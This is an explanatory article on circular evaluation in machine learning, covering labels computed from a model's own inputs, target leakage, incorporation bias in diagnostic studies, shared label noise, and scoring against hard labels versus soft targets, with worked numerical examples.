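# Circular evaluation: when test labels are computed from a model's own inputs

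## Test labels computed from a model's own inputs

In machine learning, circular evaluation means scoring a model against labels that depend on the model's own inputs or on the process that supplied its training labels. The usual sign is a score that looks too good, such as a classifier (a program that sorts examples into classes) getting 99% or 100% of unseen cases right on a problem that specialists find hard. The score can be calculated correctly, but it measures agreement with the rule or habit that produced the labels, which may differ from the condition people care about. Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, found the problem in research on sepsis and patent search. Medical researchers had warned of a closely related problem, incorporation bias, well before that.

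### A table of air readings

Take an office building with a sensor in every meeting room. Once an hour each sensor measures temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and fine dust, and the building's software stores the readings as one row of a table. The last column holds a word for the quality of the air, "poor" or "good". Nobody went into the room to check. The software writes "poor" whenever carbon dioxide exceeds 1,000 parts per million or dust exceeds 35 micrograms per cubic metre, and "good" otherwise. (The cut-offs are only for illustration.)

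Suppose an analyst wants a model that detects bad air. The four readings are the model's inputs, or features. The word in the last column is the label, the recorded answer that the analyst scores predictions against. The construct is the real condition the label is meant to record, which here is air that makes people drowsy or gives them headaches. Carbon dioxide and dust are defining features because the software calculated the label from them, while temperature and humidity are ordinary inputs.

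A hard label names one class, such as "poor". People often produce one by applying a threshold to a continuous quantity, as the building's software does, or by taking a majority vote among annotators. A soft target gives a probability for each class. If seven of ten people in a room call the air poor, that hour's soft target is 0.7 for "poor" and 0.3 for "good".

To test the model, the analyst splits the rows at random, say four fifths into a training set and one fifth into a test set. The learning program adjusts the model until it reproduces the training labels from the training inputs. The model then receives only the test inputs, and the analyst counts how often its answers match the test labels. A model that had only memorised the training rows would do badly on new ones, so a good test score is evidence of a pattern that holds beyond the training rows.

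The office table contains such a pattern: the software's own rule. The software applied it to every row before the analyst split the data, so it holds in the test set exactly as it does in the training set, and a model that has learned the two cut-offs gets nearly everything right. Reshuffling the rows doesn't change this, and neither does testing on next year's readings or another building's, as long as the same software fills in the last column.

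The test can't detect when the rule mislabels the air. Suppose one carbon dioxide sensor has drifted and reads 300 too high. It shows 1,150 in a fresh room, so the software labels the air "poor", the model predicts "poor", and the analyst counts a success. Or suppose painters are working next door and the room fills with solvent fumes, which none of the four readings reflects. The label and the prediction are both "good", so the analyst counts another success, even though the fumes have given everybody in the room a headache. In both rooms, the analyst would have got the same result by running the two-line rule without the model.

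An analyst who had written the software would be unlikely to make this mistake, but the person who trains a model is often not the person who made the table. A column headed "air quality" looks the same whether its values came from a formula or a panel of hygienists. Hagmann and Riezler point out that curators publish shared datasets and practitioners compete for the best score on them, which they can do without asking where the data came from.

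### Three situations with a similar symptom

At least three different things can produce a suspiciously high test score, and people often confuse them.

(a) The label is a function of the inputs. In the office table, anybody who has the rule and the row can work out the label without observing anything else. The inputs may determine the label only in part. If it also depends on a measurement that the model doesn't receive, the score may be high without being perfect.

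(b) The training labels and the test labels come from the same fallible process. Suppose an inspector replaces the building's formula, visiting the rooms and recording a verdict for each. He is conscientious but tends to call warm rooms stuffy. His verdicts label both the training set and the test set, so the model learns to rely on temperature and scores higher for doing so. Its predictions count as correct when they repeat the inspector's mistakes, even though no formula computes the labels from the inputs.

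(c) Test rows, or near copies of them, were in the training data. The sensors may log every reading twice, or log once a minute, so that neighbouring rows are almost identical. A random split can then put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set, and the model can predict the test label from the copy it memorized.

Circular evaluation covers the formula and the inspector. Repeated rows are a different fault, which can be fixed by deleting the copies or by keeping all the rows from one room and day on the same side of the split. A table full of copies may still have sound labels, for example if a laboratory analysed an air sample for each one, and a table with no duplicates can be circular in every row.

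Fallible labels do not always make a model look better than it is. In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) show that a medical test looks more accurate than it is if it and the standard used to judge it tend to err on the same patients. If their errors are independent, the test looks less accurate than it is, because it is marked wrong when it is right and the standard is not. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, give an example in which a fallible standard may have made a test look worse. A study of chest CT scans for COVID-19 treated a single swab test as the truth and found that the scans correctly cleared only 25% of the patients without the disease. But the swab can miss early infections, so some of the scans' apparent false alarms may have been real cases.

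Unlike a chest scanner, which does not learn from the swab, a classifier learns from its labels, so it is much more likely to end up with the same errors as whoever supplied them. Label noise that follows no pattern in the inputs will still lower its score. But the classifier can learn a habit that does follow the inputs, such as the inspector's dislike of warm rooms, and then be marked correct for repeating it.

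### Leakage

Data miners call the broader family of such faults "leakage". In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman and colleagues (2012) define it as the introduction of information about the target (the label) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from", which is why it is commonly called "target leakage". They wrote after controversies over two public competitions, the INFORMS 2010 Data Mining Challenge and the IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge, and complained that earlier writing had left the idea largely unexplored.

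Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, took the idea into scientific research, where a model's score serves as evidence for a claim about the world. For them leakage is a spurious relationship between inputs and label, an artifact of how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They sort it into eight types:

| Type | What goes wrong |
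|---|---|
| No test set | The researcher scores the model on its own training rows |
| Joint pre-processing | The researcher fills in missing values or resamples before splitting the data |
| Joint feature selection | Test rows help to decide which inputs the model gets |
| Duplicates | The same row sits in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | An input stands in for the outcome, such as blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure |
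| Temporal leakage | A model that should predict the future trains on data from after the test period |
| Dependent samples | Different observations of one patient sit in both sets |
| Sampling bias | The test set leaves out hard cases, such as borderline autism |

This table has no separate line for labels computed from inputs, though it has one for repeated rows and covers near copies under dependent samples. The closest entry is illegitimate features. Kapoor and Narayanan don't divide that entry into sub-types, because whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem and takes knowledge of the field to judge.

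Kapoor and Narayanan's count of affected studies has changed over time. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, reported 329 papers in 17 fields, drawn from 20 earlier publications that had found errors. The journal version drew on 22 publications but reported only 294 papers, probably partly because of stricter counting. The preprint counts all 62 papers in one radiology review as affected, while their later running list includes only 16 of them. That list, also titled *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* and hosted by Princeton University, has the latest count, 648 papers in 30 fields as of a May 2024 update. Almost a quarter of these papers (156) come from a single review of legal research.

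Kapoor and Narayanan regard their survey as a lower bound on leakage of all kinds combined, since most of the reviews behind it looked only at the text of papers and not at the code. Seven of the 41 entries in the running list mention illegitimate features, most of them alongside other faults, and no entry treats labels calculated from the inputs as a separate category. The total of 648 affected papers therefore can't be used to estimate how common circular evaluation is.

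### Incorporation bias

In medicine, this problem is called incorporation bias. A study of diagnostic accuracy compares the test under study, called the index test, with a reference standard, the procedure used to decide who has the disease. It reports sensitivity, the share of sick patients who test positive, and specificity, the share of healthy patients who test negative. Incorporation bias occurs when the result of the index test helps determine the result of the reference standard. Kohn and colleagues expect this to make both figures higher than they would be with an independent standard. Their clearest example is a study of how well troponin T, a protein in the blood, predicts major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, which the study defined by raised troponin.

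According to the Catalog of Bias, this happens most often when the reference standard is a composite of several tests. For example, some studies of prostate-specific antigen fit situation (a) because the antigen level was one of the criteria for deciding who had prostate cancer.

Inputs can also affect test labels less directly, through a doctor's judgement. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, discuss a study of whether X-rays and CT scans can show that a child's cerebrospinal shunt (a tube that drains fluid from around the brain) has failed. The study counted a shunt as failed if the neurosurgeon decided to operate, and the neurosurgeons had undoubtedly looked at the scans. Worster and Carpenter are not very concerned, because the scans did poorly even with this advantage, so the conclusion that they are not much good still holds. The bias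 "really matters", they write, when a study reports excellent results. Kohn and colleagues describe a clearer case. Two cardiologists decided who had heart failure from patients' charts, which included chest X-rays, and the best clinical predictor of heart failure was an enlarged heart on the chest X-ray. Kohn and colleagues point out that this shows only that the cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight.

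A circular figure can depend very little on the test itself, as a recent re-examination of a 2004 study shows. In that study, researchers screened 5,649 patients before surgery for disorders of primary hemostasis, the first stage of stopping a bleed. Among patients with a history of bleeding, 256 had at least one abnormal result on seven laboratory tests, and the researchers classed those 256 as having "impaired hemostasis". They then reported how well each test detected impaired hemostasis. One test of platelet function was abnormal in 250 of the 256, a detection rate of 97.7%. Calatzis, Spannagl and Wittmann (2026), in *Circular validation in diagnostic research*, filled a spreadsheet with random numbers for 256 imaginary patients and seven imaginary tests, set the cut-offs so that each test came out positive as often as in the original, and got the same detection rates. This was almost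 inevitable, because each rate is just the share of abnormal results on one test among people selected for having an abnormal result on at least one of the tests. The platelet test may still be a good one. The 2004 study has about 150 citations, and the manufacturer still quotes its figure, rounded to 98%, in the instructions for the test.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. The review *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* pooled studies from traditional Chinese medicine in which the definition of a syndrome included the tongue signs under test, or did not clearly exclude them. It concludes that the accuracy figures may be inflated to an unknown degree, and that no statistical adjustment in the pooling can make the diagnoses independent of the tongue signs.

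Item 7 of QUADAS, a checklist of fourteen questions about the quality of diagnostic studies, is whether the reference standard was independent of the index test. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, applied the checklist to three studies that prosecutors in American courts cite as evidence that trained police officers can recognise drugged drivers. Kane answered no to item 7 for all three.

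### Circular features and illegitimate features

Hagmann and Riezler distinguish this problem from the use of "illegitimate features". Their example of an illegitimate feature is the patient number in a dataset compiled from several medical institutions. Sick and healthy cases came from particular institutions, each with its own run of consecutive numbers, so the number predicted the diagnosis. This link was an accident of how the dataset was compiled and would not hold at another hospital.

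Someone deliberately defined the label "poor" in terms of carbon dioxide, probably for defensible reasons, and the relation is exact. Hagmann and Riezler describe this kind of relation between a circular feature and the label as legitimate and deterministic. Blood-pressure drugs are a different case, because doctors prescribe them in response to the diagnosis, and taking them is not what defines it.

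The distinction matters because the usual checks for leakage test whether an input's link to the label is spurious and whether the input would be available at prediction time. A carbon dioxide reading passes both checks, since it is available before the prediction is made and will have the same relation to the label in the next building. A researcher could therefore justify every input and still be measuring only how well the model reproduces the rule that defines the labels. Testing at a second site would expose the problem with patient numbers, but it would not expose the circular feature if that site takes the same measurements and applies the same definition.

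Hagmann and Riezler therefore object to circular features for a different reason. They argue that training a model on a known definition defeats the purpose of machine learning, which is to apply learned patterns to new cases and perhaps discover patterns nobody had written down. The model fails where the defining measurements are missing or incomplete, and the other inputs, which might have held something new, contribute nothing. The two categories can still overlap. In their patent data, the citations that patent examiners add help define the label, and they also arrive too late for a tool meant to assist the examiner.

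## Why such labels can be predicted almost perfectly

A classifier's score depends on how fully the inputs determine the label, and on how much of that relationship the classifier can learn from its training examples. When a formula calculates the label from the inputs, the inputs determine the label completely. If the formula ends in a cut-off, the classifier needs surprisingly few examples to find it.

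### The ceiling on the score

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach on a given task with given inputs. If an example with inputs x has label 1 with probability η(x), the best prediction is the more likely class, which is wrong with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all inputs (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*). For example, if an inspector calls rooms with a certain set of air readings "poor" 70% of the time, every model using only these readings will be wrong on at least 30% of those rooms.

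Suppose the label is 1 when a statistic s(x), computed from the inputs, exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Then η is either 0 or 1 for every x, so the Bayes error is zero. This holds even if the rule describes the construct badly, because the calculation doesn't involve the construct.

People who build artificial benchmarks choose the highest accuracy a model can reach. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models sort imaginary robots into two kinds. A robot's features give it a score, and the score sets the odds of each label. A robot whose score is 0.5 away from zero gets the more likely label 89% of the time, and one whose score is at least 1.5 away gets it more than 99% of the time. Only 8% of the robots score less than 1.5 from zero, so a model that knows every feature can reach 99% accuracy. With a plain cut-off at zero, it could reach 100%.

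The ceiling on a model's score depends on who or what supplied the labels. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Ushio and colleagues estimated the Bayes error from the answers of about 50 people per image. The estimate was higher than the error of an actual model, which was wrong on only 0.05% of the test images. The people had seen the photographs after they were shrunk, whereas the official labels were in effect assigned before the shrinking and so were less uncertain. Ushio and colleagues also suggest comparing scores with the ceiling as a check, since a model that reaches it may have trained on the test set. This check doesn't work for circular labels, because a model can reach the ceiling without having seen any test rows.

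### Finding the cut-off

A Bayes error of zero doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the rule, but for a single cut-off t, we can easily calculate how close it gets. Suppose s is uniform between 0 and 1, and the learner has n training examples and uses only column s. Every training example with s below t has label 0 and every one above has label 1, so t must lie between the highest s labelled 0 and the lowest s labelled 1. The learner puts its cut-off midway between these two values.

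1. Let L be the distance from t down to the nearest training point. The chance that no point lies within a distance d below t is (1 − d)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nd), so L averages about 1/n. The distance R up to the nearest point above t behaves in the same way.
2. The middle of the gap misses t by half the difference between the two distances, |R − L|/2.
3. L and R are close to independent exponential variables with mean 1/n. The absolute difference between two such variables also averages 1/n, so the expected miss is 1/(2n).
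4. New examples get the wrong answer only if they fall between the cut and t. As s is uniform, their share equals the miss. With 1,000 training examples the expected error is 0.05%.

A cruder learner does almost as well. *An Exponential Deterministic--Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (2026) treats the case where the threshold is a random point. If the learner always puts the cut at the nearest training point on one particular side, the expected error with n training examples is 1/(n + 2). For any cut that agrees with the training labels, it is at most 2/(n + 2). With 1,000 examples, these are about 0.1% and 0.2%. An unlucky sample is unlikely to raise the error much. By a standard result, which *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) uses, (1/ε)·log(1/δ) examples are enough to keep the error of a one-sided cut below ε with probability 1 − δ. So with 1,000 examples,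 there is at most a 1% chance that the error exceeds 0.46%.

Assuming that s is uniform is a minor restriction, since one can replace any continuous statistic with its rank. It matters much more that the labels contain no noise relative to the rule. In that case, as *On Biased Random Walks, Corrupted Intervals, and Learning Under Adversarial Design* (2020) points out, two points close to the threshold, one on either side, are enough to locate it. The office software's labels are noise-free in this sense, even in the room where its sensor has drifted.

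### From the label to the construct

If a model matches the label in 99% of test cases, and the label is right about the construct in 80% of those same cases, then the model is right about the construct in between 79% and 81% of them.

On the 99% of rows where model and label agree, both are right or both are wrong. On the remaining 1%, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two classes. The model's accuracy on the construct is therefore 79% if the label is right on all of those rows, 81% if the label is wrong on all of them, and 79.4% if the disagreements fall at random. In general, the model's accuracy on the construct differs from the label's accuracy by at most the model's error rate against the label. This is the triangle inequality for error rates, a well-known result that *Learning from Multiple Sources* (Crammer, Kearns and Wortman, 2008) uses to build a theory of learning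 from several imperfect sources of labels.

Under this bound, a model that agrees 80% of the time with a label that is right 80% of the time could be anywhere from 60% to 100% accurate on the construct. A near-perfect score puts the model's accuracy close to the label's own accuracy, which nobody can calculate from the test set. For the same label, raising the score from 99% to 99.9% only narrows the range to between 79.9% and 80.1%.

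### Nine trials

A small example shows where the label's errors come from. A warehouse holds old machines, each with its own probability p of starting on a given morning. The values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The construct is whether a machine starts more often than not, meaning p exceeds one half. Nobody can observe p directly, so an inspector tries each machine nine times and labels it "reliable" if it starts at least five times. The model's input is the number of successful starts.

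Against the inspector's label the model scores 100%, as it only has to find the cut between four and five.

We can work out its accuracy on the construct by treating each trial as a random number between 0 and 1, with the machine starting if the number is below p. The nine trials and p are then ten random points on a line. If the machine started k times, k of the other points lie below p, so p is number k + 1 from the bottom. Each position is equally likely, so each count from zero to nine is too. p exceeds one half exactly when at most k of the ten points lie below one half, which has the same probability as getting at most k heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. For k = 5 this is 638/1,024, or 62.3%.

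The third question is how well the model predicts the label that the inspector would give after nine fresh trials of the same machine. The nine new points can be interleaved with the ten old ones in 92,378 equally likely ways. With k = 5, 38,251 of these (41.4%) put fewer than five new points below p, so that the second label differs from the first. The two labels therefore match 58.6% of the time.

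| Successful starts | Chance that p exceeds one half | Chance that nine fresh trials give "reliable" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.3% | 58.6% |
| 6 | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| 7 | 94.5% | 87.0% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Average | 87.7% | 82.8% |

Counts from zero to four mirror these, so the averages hold for the whole warehouse. The model predicts the construct correctly 87.7% of the time and fresh labels 82.8% of the time. No other rule based on the count would do better, since "reliable" is the more likely answer in every row of the table. Most of the errors come from machines that started four or five times. The hard label is the same for five starts as for nine, though a soft target would distinguish them.

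The inspector can improve the label by running more trials, but the circular score doesn't register the improvement. The same calculation for one trial and for 99 gives:

| Trials per machine | Score on the label | Accuracy on the construct | Score on fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| 9 | 100% | 87.7% | 82.8% |
| 99 | 100% | 96.0% | 94.4% |

### Shared noise

The 17.2-point gap between 100% and 82.8% comes from shared noise, which is chance error in a measurement used for both the input and the label. Shared noise makes the two agree more than they would if the label came from fresh measurements. If a machine with p = 0.45 happens to start six times out of nine, that luck raises the count in the input and also makes the label "reliable". The model predicts "reliable" from the count, and the test marks it correct. In nine fresh trials, the machine would probably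 start fewer than six times.

An imaginary expert who knows every machine's p exactly would do best to guess that the inspector's label is "reliable" whenever p exceeds one half. As shown above, that guess matches the label 87.7% of the time, so the expert scores 12.3 points below the model on this test. On the construct, however, the expert scores 100% and the model 87.7%. Any predictor that beats 87.7% on the nine-trial label must have information about the chance outcomes of those particular trials. This is also why the model's score would fall if the label were computed from trials it hasn't seen.

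Similarly, if any fallible label is right with probability a, a model is right with probability c, and their errors are independent, then they agree with probability ac + (1 − a)(1 − c). If the label is right 80% of the time, agreement can't exceed 80%, even for a perfect model. A model that matches such a label 99% of the time must share the label's errors. Lam and Stork's *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (2003) first assumes independence and works out how many noisily labelled test examples are worth one correctly labelled example. It then derives upper and lower bounds on the true error rate when that assumption fails. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) likewise distinguishes errors in correctness labels that are independent of a language model's confidence scores from errors that are correlated with them.

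The dependence doesn't have to be strong to inflate the measured sensitivity. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference standard detects 50 of 100 sick patients and produces no false positives, while the new test detects 80 of the 100. If the two tests err independently, the new test detects 40 of the 50 patients that the standard detects, and the study correctly reports a sensitivity of 80%. If their results among the sick have a correlation of 0.4, the new test detects 48 of those 50 and only 32 of the 50 that the standard misses. Its true sensitivity is still 80%, but the study reports 96%.

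### Partial circularity

Often the model receives only some of the features that define the label, or less precise versions of them. Its score is then below 100%, which makes the circularity harder to notice.

In the office example, the software writes "poor" if carbon dioxide or dust is over its limit. Suppose the model doesn't get the dust readings, and carbon dioxide is over the limit in 30% of rows and dust in 10%, independently of each other. When carbon dioxide is over, the label is certain to be "poor". Otherwise the model predicts "good" and is right unless dust is over, so 90% of the time. Its total score is 30% plus 90% of 70%, or 93%, against 63% for always predicting "good". Many analysts would be pleased with 93% and suspect nothing, although the model has learned only half of the rule.

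Hagmann and Riezler measured this effect in their patent data. A neural network had to find the earlier patents relevant to a new application. A patent was labeled relevant if the inventor or an examiner had cited it, or if it belonged to the same patent family as the application. They scored the network with F1, which combines the share of relevant patents it found with the share of its finds that were relevant. With only measures of textual similarity as inputs, the network scored 75.9%. Adding the inventors' citations raised the score to 83%, and adding the examiners' citations as well raised it to nearly 100%, even though the network still had no information on patent families. Few people would be suspicious of a score of 83% on its own, but about seven points of it came from including part of the label's definition in the inputs.

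The warehouse counterpart is a model given only five of the inspector's nine trials. By the same calculation as before, it matches the nine-trial label 90.5% of the time, predicts the construct correctly 84.4% of the time, and matches a label from nine fresh trials 80.4% of the time. Shared noise still adds ten points to its score, and it still scores higher than the expert who knows p.

If the model gets a noisy copy of the statistic, its accuracy depends on how closely the copy follows the original. Suppose both are normally distributed with correlation ρ and the cutoff is the average, so that half the labels are positive. Sheppard's formula, which appears in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), gives the probability that the two fall on different sides of the cutoff as arccos(ρ)/π. A copy with a correlation of 0.9 therefore matches the label 85.6% of the time, and one with a correlation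 of 0.99 matches it 95.5% of the time. To reach 99%, the correlation must be about 0.9995. The formula also holds, in the limit of many voters, for two majority votes whose individual ballots are correlated. A score of 99% or more on a balanced label of this kind therefore suggests that the model has a nearly exact copy of the statistic, though a score of 85% can still involve a good deal of circularity.

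Forecasts can be partly circular too. In tutorial slides on the validity of machine learning, Riezler and Hagmann warn that a measurement taken now resembles the later measurement that will define the label, especially if the makers of the dataset filled gaps by repeating the last known value. Suppose the correlation between one hour's carbon dioxide reading and the next is 0.9, and the label depends only on whether the later reading is above average. By Sheppard's formula, a model that expects no change is right 85.6% of the time. If the software also filled in 30% of the later readings by copying the earlier ones, the model is certain to be right on those, and its score rises to about 90% without any improvement in forecasting.

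### Which models fit the rule

The score measures how well a model reproduces the rule, so it also depends on whether that kind of model can express the rule. A decision tree compares individual inputs with cut-offs, so it can represent the office software's rule exactly, with one comparison for carbon dioxide and one for dust. A linear model compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a single cut-off, so it can express a rule with one cut-off on one column, but not two cut-offs joined by "or".

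A simple case shows how much accuracy the linear model loses. The two readings are independent and rescaled to be uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is "poor" if either exceeds 0.707, which makes half the rows poor. The "good" rows fill a square in one corner of the plot, and a linear model has to separate them from the rest with a straight line. The best line, where the two readings add up to 0.943, cuts off the outer corner of the square and includes two small triangles outside it, so it misclassifies one sixth of all rows. The linear model therefore can't exceed 83.3% accuracy, while the tree can approach 100% with enough data.

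A different rule would reverse the order. If the software wrote "poor" whenever the two rescaled readings added up to more than 1, the linear model could label every case correctly. A tree would have to approximate the sloping boundary with steps, and with three splits (one on the first reading, then one on the second reading on each side) it would reach 87.5% accuracy. Neither result is evidence about which model is better at recognising air that gives people headaches.

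Neural networks can approximate either rule, but not always equally well. Hagmann and Riezler trained networks on 45 clinical measurements from 620 intensive-care patients to predict organ-failure scores used in the definition of sepsis. The liver score depends only on four cut-offs in the level of bilirubin, a waste product in the blood, and the network got it right 98.1% of the time. The kidney score is the worse of two results, one based on creatinine and the other on urine output, and a nearly identical network got it right 92.2% of the time. The Bayes error is zero in both cases. A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain the liver network's 1.9% error, because it had more than 320,000 training rows. Even if each patient counted as a single row, four well-placed cut-offs on bilirubin would get only about 0.3% wrong.

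A leaderboard built on such labels may therefore rank models by how well their form suits the rule. Under the earlier bound, if the label is right 80% of the time, a model that agrees with it 98% of the time is right about the construct between 78% and 82% of the time. A model that agrees with it 99% of the time is right between 79% and 81% of the time, so the second-place model could be the better one. In the warehouse example, the ranking is certain to be wrong, because the expert who knows every p would finish behind the model that only counts starts.

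## Hard labels and soft targets as standards for scoring

In the warehouse, a machine that starts five times out of nine gets the same hard label as one that starts every time. Their soft targets would differ, which is a good reason to score models against soft targets. Doing so doesn't prevent circular evaluation, though, because a formula can compute a probability from a model's inputs as easily as it can compute a class.

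### What a single class leaves out

*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) examines 6,902 recordings of Italian speakers acting out one of seven emotions, each judged by five listeners. The listeners were unanimous on 1,792 recordings, about a quarter, and tied on 715. For ties, the software chose whichever tied emotion came first in its list, so the hard label is a single emotion however the listeners voted. Classifiers trained on these labels matched them on 92.3% of the unanimous test recordings and 48.4% of the tied ones. Some of the mismatches on ties are hardly mistakes. If two listeners hear joy, two hear surprise and one hears fear, "joy" and "surprise" have an equal claim, but the classifier gets credit for only one of them.

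Any cut-off can turn two close numbers into opposites, as *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) points out for predictions and targets that are both cut at 0.5. If the target is 0.52, a prediction of 0.48 counts as wrong and a prediction of 0.99 counts as right. Scores that depend on such flips are unstable. *Validation of Soft Classification Models using Partial Class Memberships* (2013) tested this on the grading of brain tumours called astrocytomas, using versions of sensitivity and specificity that count borderline cases as partly one grade and partly another. Over 125 repetitions of training and testing, these versions had 39% to 84% less variance than the usual ones.

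Hard labels do damage when they record the majority vote, not because they name one class at a time. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), classifiers trained on one randomly drawn vote at a time predicted the annotators' distribution about as well as classifiers trained on the full distribution, while classifiers trained on the majority vote did much worse. Random draws include the minority's answers in the right proportion as long as the program keeps drawing new ones. The longer the program reused the same draw, the worse the classifiers did.

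### Accuracy, Brier score and divergence

Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the model's most probable class matches the hard label. Two other common measures compare all the predicted probabilities, q, with the soft target, p. Summed over the classes, the Brier score is Σ(q − p)² and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is Σ p·ln(p/q). Both are zero for an exact match, and lower is better. Researchers report the average over the test set.

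Suppose seven of ten people in a room call the air poor, so the soft target for "poor" is 0.7 and the majority label is "poor". Model A gives "poor" a probability of 0.65, and model B gives it 0.98.

| | Model A (65%) | Model B (98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable class matches the majority label | Yes | Yes |
| Brier score against the soft target | 0.005 | 0.157 |
| Divergence from the soft target | 0.006 | 0.577 |
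| Brier score against the majority label | 0.245 | 0.001 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models. Model A is much closer to what the people said, but the two measures show this only when computed against the soft target. Model B gets the better Brier score against the majority label.

Calibration error has the same weakness. An analyst calculates it by grouping predictions by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) examines what happens when someone first uses a threshold to convert soft targets to hard labels. Suppose that in each of 100 rooms, 70% of people call the air poor. A model that predicts 70% for every room matches these proportions exactly, but the majority label is "poor" in all 100 rooms, so the model appears underconfident by 30 percentage points.

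The divergence is not symmetric. In the direction given above, the penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for a class that some annotators chose approaches zero. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, prefer this direction because they think the reverse divergence would be lowest for a model that puts all its probability on the top class, but that isn't right for a classifier that can output any probabilities. If the annotators split 60/30/10, such a model has a reverse divergence of 0.51, while a model that matches the split exactly has a divergence of zero in both directions.

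No single score is reliable. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which scores models on tweets that annotators read differently, warns that a model can do well on contested tweets by predicting about 0.5 for everything, since the votes on those tweets are close to 0.5. The paper therefore adds a calibration measure and a rank correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement. A model that predicts about 0.5 for everything does badly on the correlation because it is as uncertain about clear tweets as about contested ones.

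### Where the probabilities come from

A soft target can remove circularity only if it contains information about the construct that doesn't come from the model's inputs. Whether it contains such information depends on who or what supplied the probabilities.

Annotators' votes are the most promising source, but their value depends on what the annotators observed. Ten people sitting in the room would notice the solvent fumes from next door. If they saw only the four sensor readings on a screen, they would miss the fumes, and their votes would be little more than an informal version of the software's rule. With photographs, text and recordings, annotators usually judge the same material that the model receives, so their votes are good evidence of how people perceive it but weaker evidence of anything else, such as what a speaker felt. A model trained on votes from the same group can also learn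 the group's shared habits.

Another model's probabilities can differ a great deal from people's. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) recruited 480 people to judge ordinary handwritten digits and images that a program had made by blending two digits, with about six people per image. The blended images' original labels came from the probabilities of an existing digit classifier. For about a third of these images, the majority chose a different digit from the original label.

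They then trained small networks on either the classifier's labels or the people's soft targets. On blended images that people disagreed about, networks trained on the classifier's labels scored 77% to 88% against those labels but only 54% to 56% against the people's majority choice. Networks trained on the people's soft targets scored 50% to 59% against the classifier's labels and 59% to 65% against the majority choice. Anyone who had only the classifier's labels would have picked the networks that agreed less often with people. The same can happen when a language model writes the labels.

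The third source is a smoothed function of a statistic. The office software could pass the carbon dioxide reading through an S-shaped curve instead of a cut-off and write "poor, probability 0.85". A model that receives the reading can learn the curve and reproduce this target, even though the target looks like an honest statement of uncertainty. When the sensor drifts, the target and the prediction will both be wrong by the same amount.

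In the warehouse, when a machine has started k times, its p is the (k + 1)th smallest of ten random points between 0 and 1. The average position of that point is (k + 1)/11, so (k + 1)/11 is a sensible soft target for the machine. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) uses the same formula to rescore hate speech classifiers on 1,200 items with three to six annotators each. If k of N annotators say yes, the soft target is (k + 1)/(N + 2).

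In the warehouse, however, the model receives k and can calculate (k + 1)/11 exactly, so its Brier score and its divergence are both zero. But k does not determine p. Among machines with k starts, p varies around (k + 1)/11 with variance (k + 1)(10 − k)/(121 × 12). The product (k + 1)(10 − k) averages 22 over the ten equally likely counts, so the average variance is 22/1,452, or 1/66. No prediction based on the count can have a lower mean squared error against p. The typical error is the square root of 1/66, about 12 percentage points, and the test against the soft target does not measure it.

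Like the hard test, the soft test ranks the expert below the model. If the expert, who knows every p, reports it, her mean squared error against (k + 1)/11 is 1/66, and the model's is zero. Against the share of successful starts in nine fresh trials, the expert's error is 1/54, all of it due to chance in those trials, and the model's is 1/54 + 1/66. A soft target from fresh measurements is still noisy, but the input doesn't share that noise, so it adds the same amount to everyone's error and the ranking is correct.

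### Training on votes and training on the majority

In several recent experiments, researchers trained the same kind of model on either hard labels or soft targets, then scored it against both. Giordano and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of three existing speech models and tested them on 1,380 recordings by speakers absent from the training set. Their hard score is the share of each emotion's recordings that the classifier recognised, averaged over the seven emotions.

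Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin (2026), in *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification*, used 715 pages from 171 medieval Hebrew manuscripts in 14 types of script. An expert had scored the manuscripts for their similarity to regional styles and ways of writing, and the researchers used a formula to convert these scores into probabilities. The formula doesn't use the page images, so the targets are not circular. On 115 pages, the most probable script differed from the hard label. For the comparison, the researchers kept all pages from a manuscript in either the training set or the test set. Accuracy was 54% under this split, compared with 97% when pages from the same manuscript could be in both sets.

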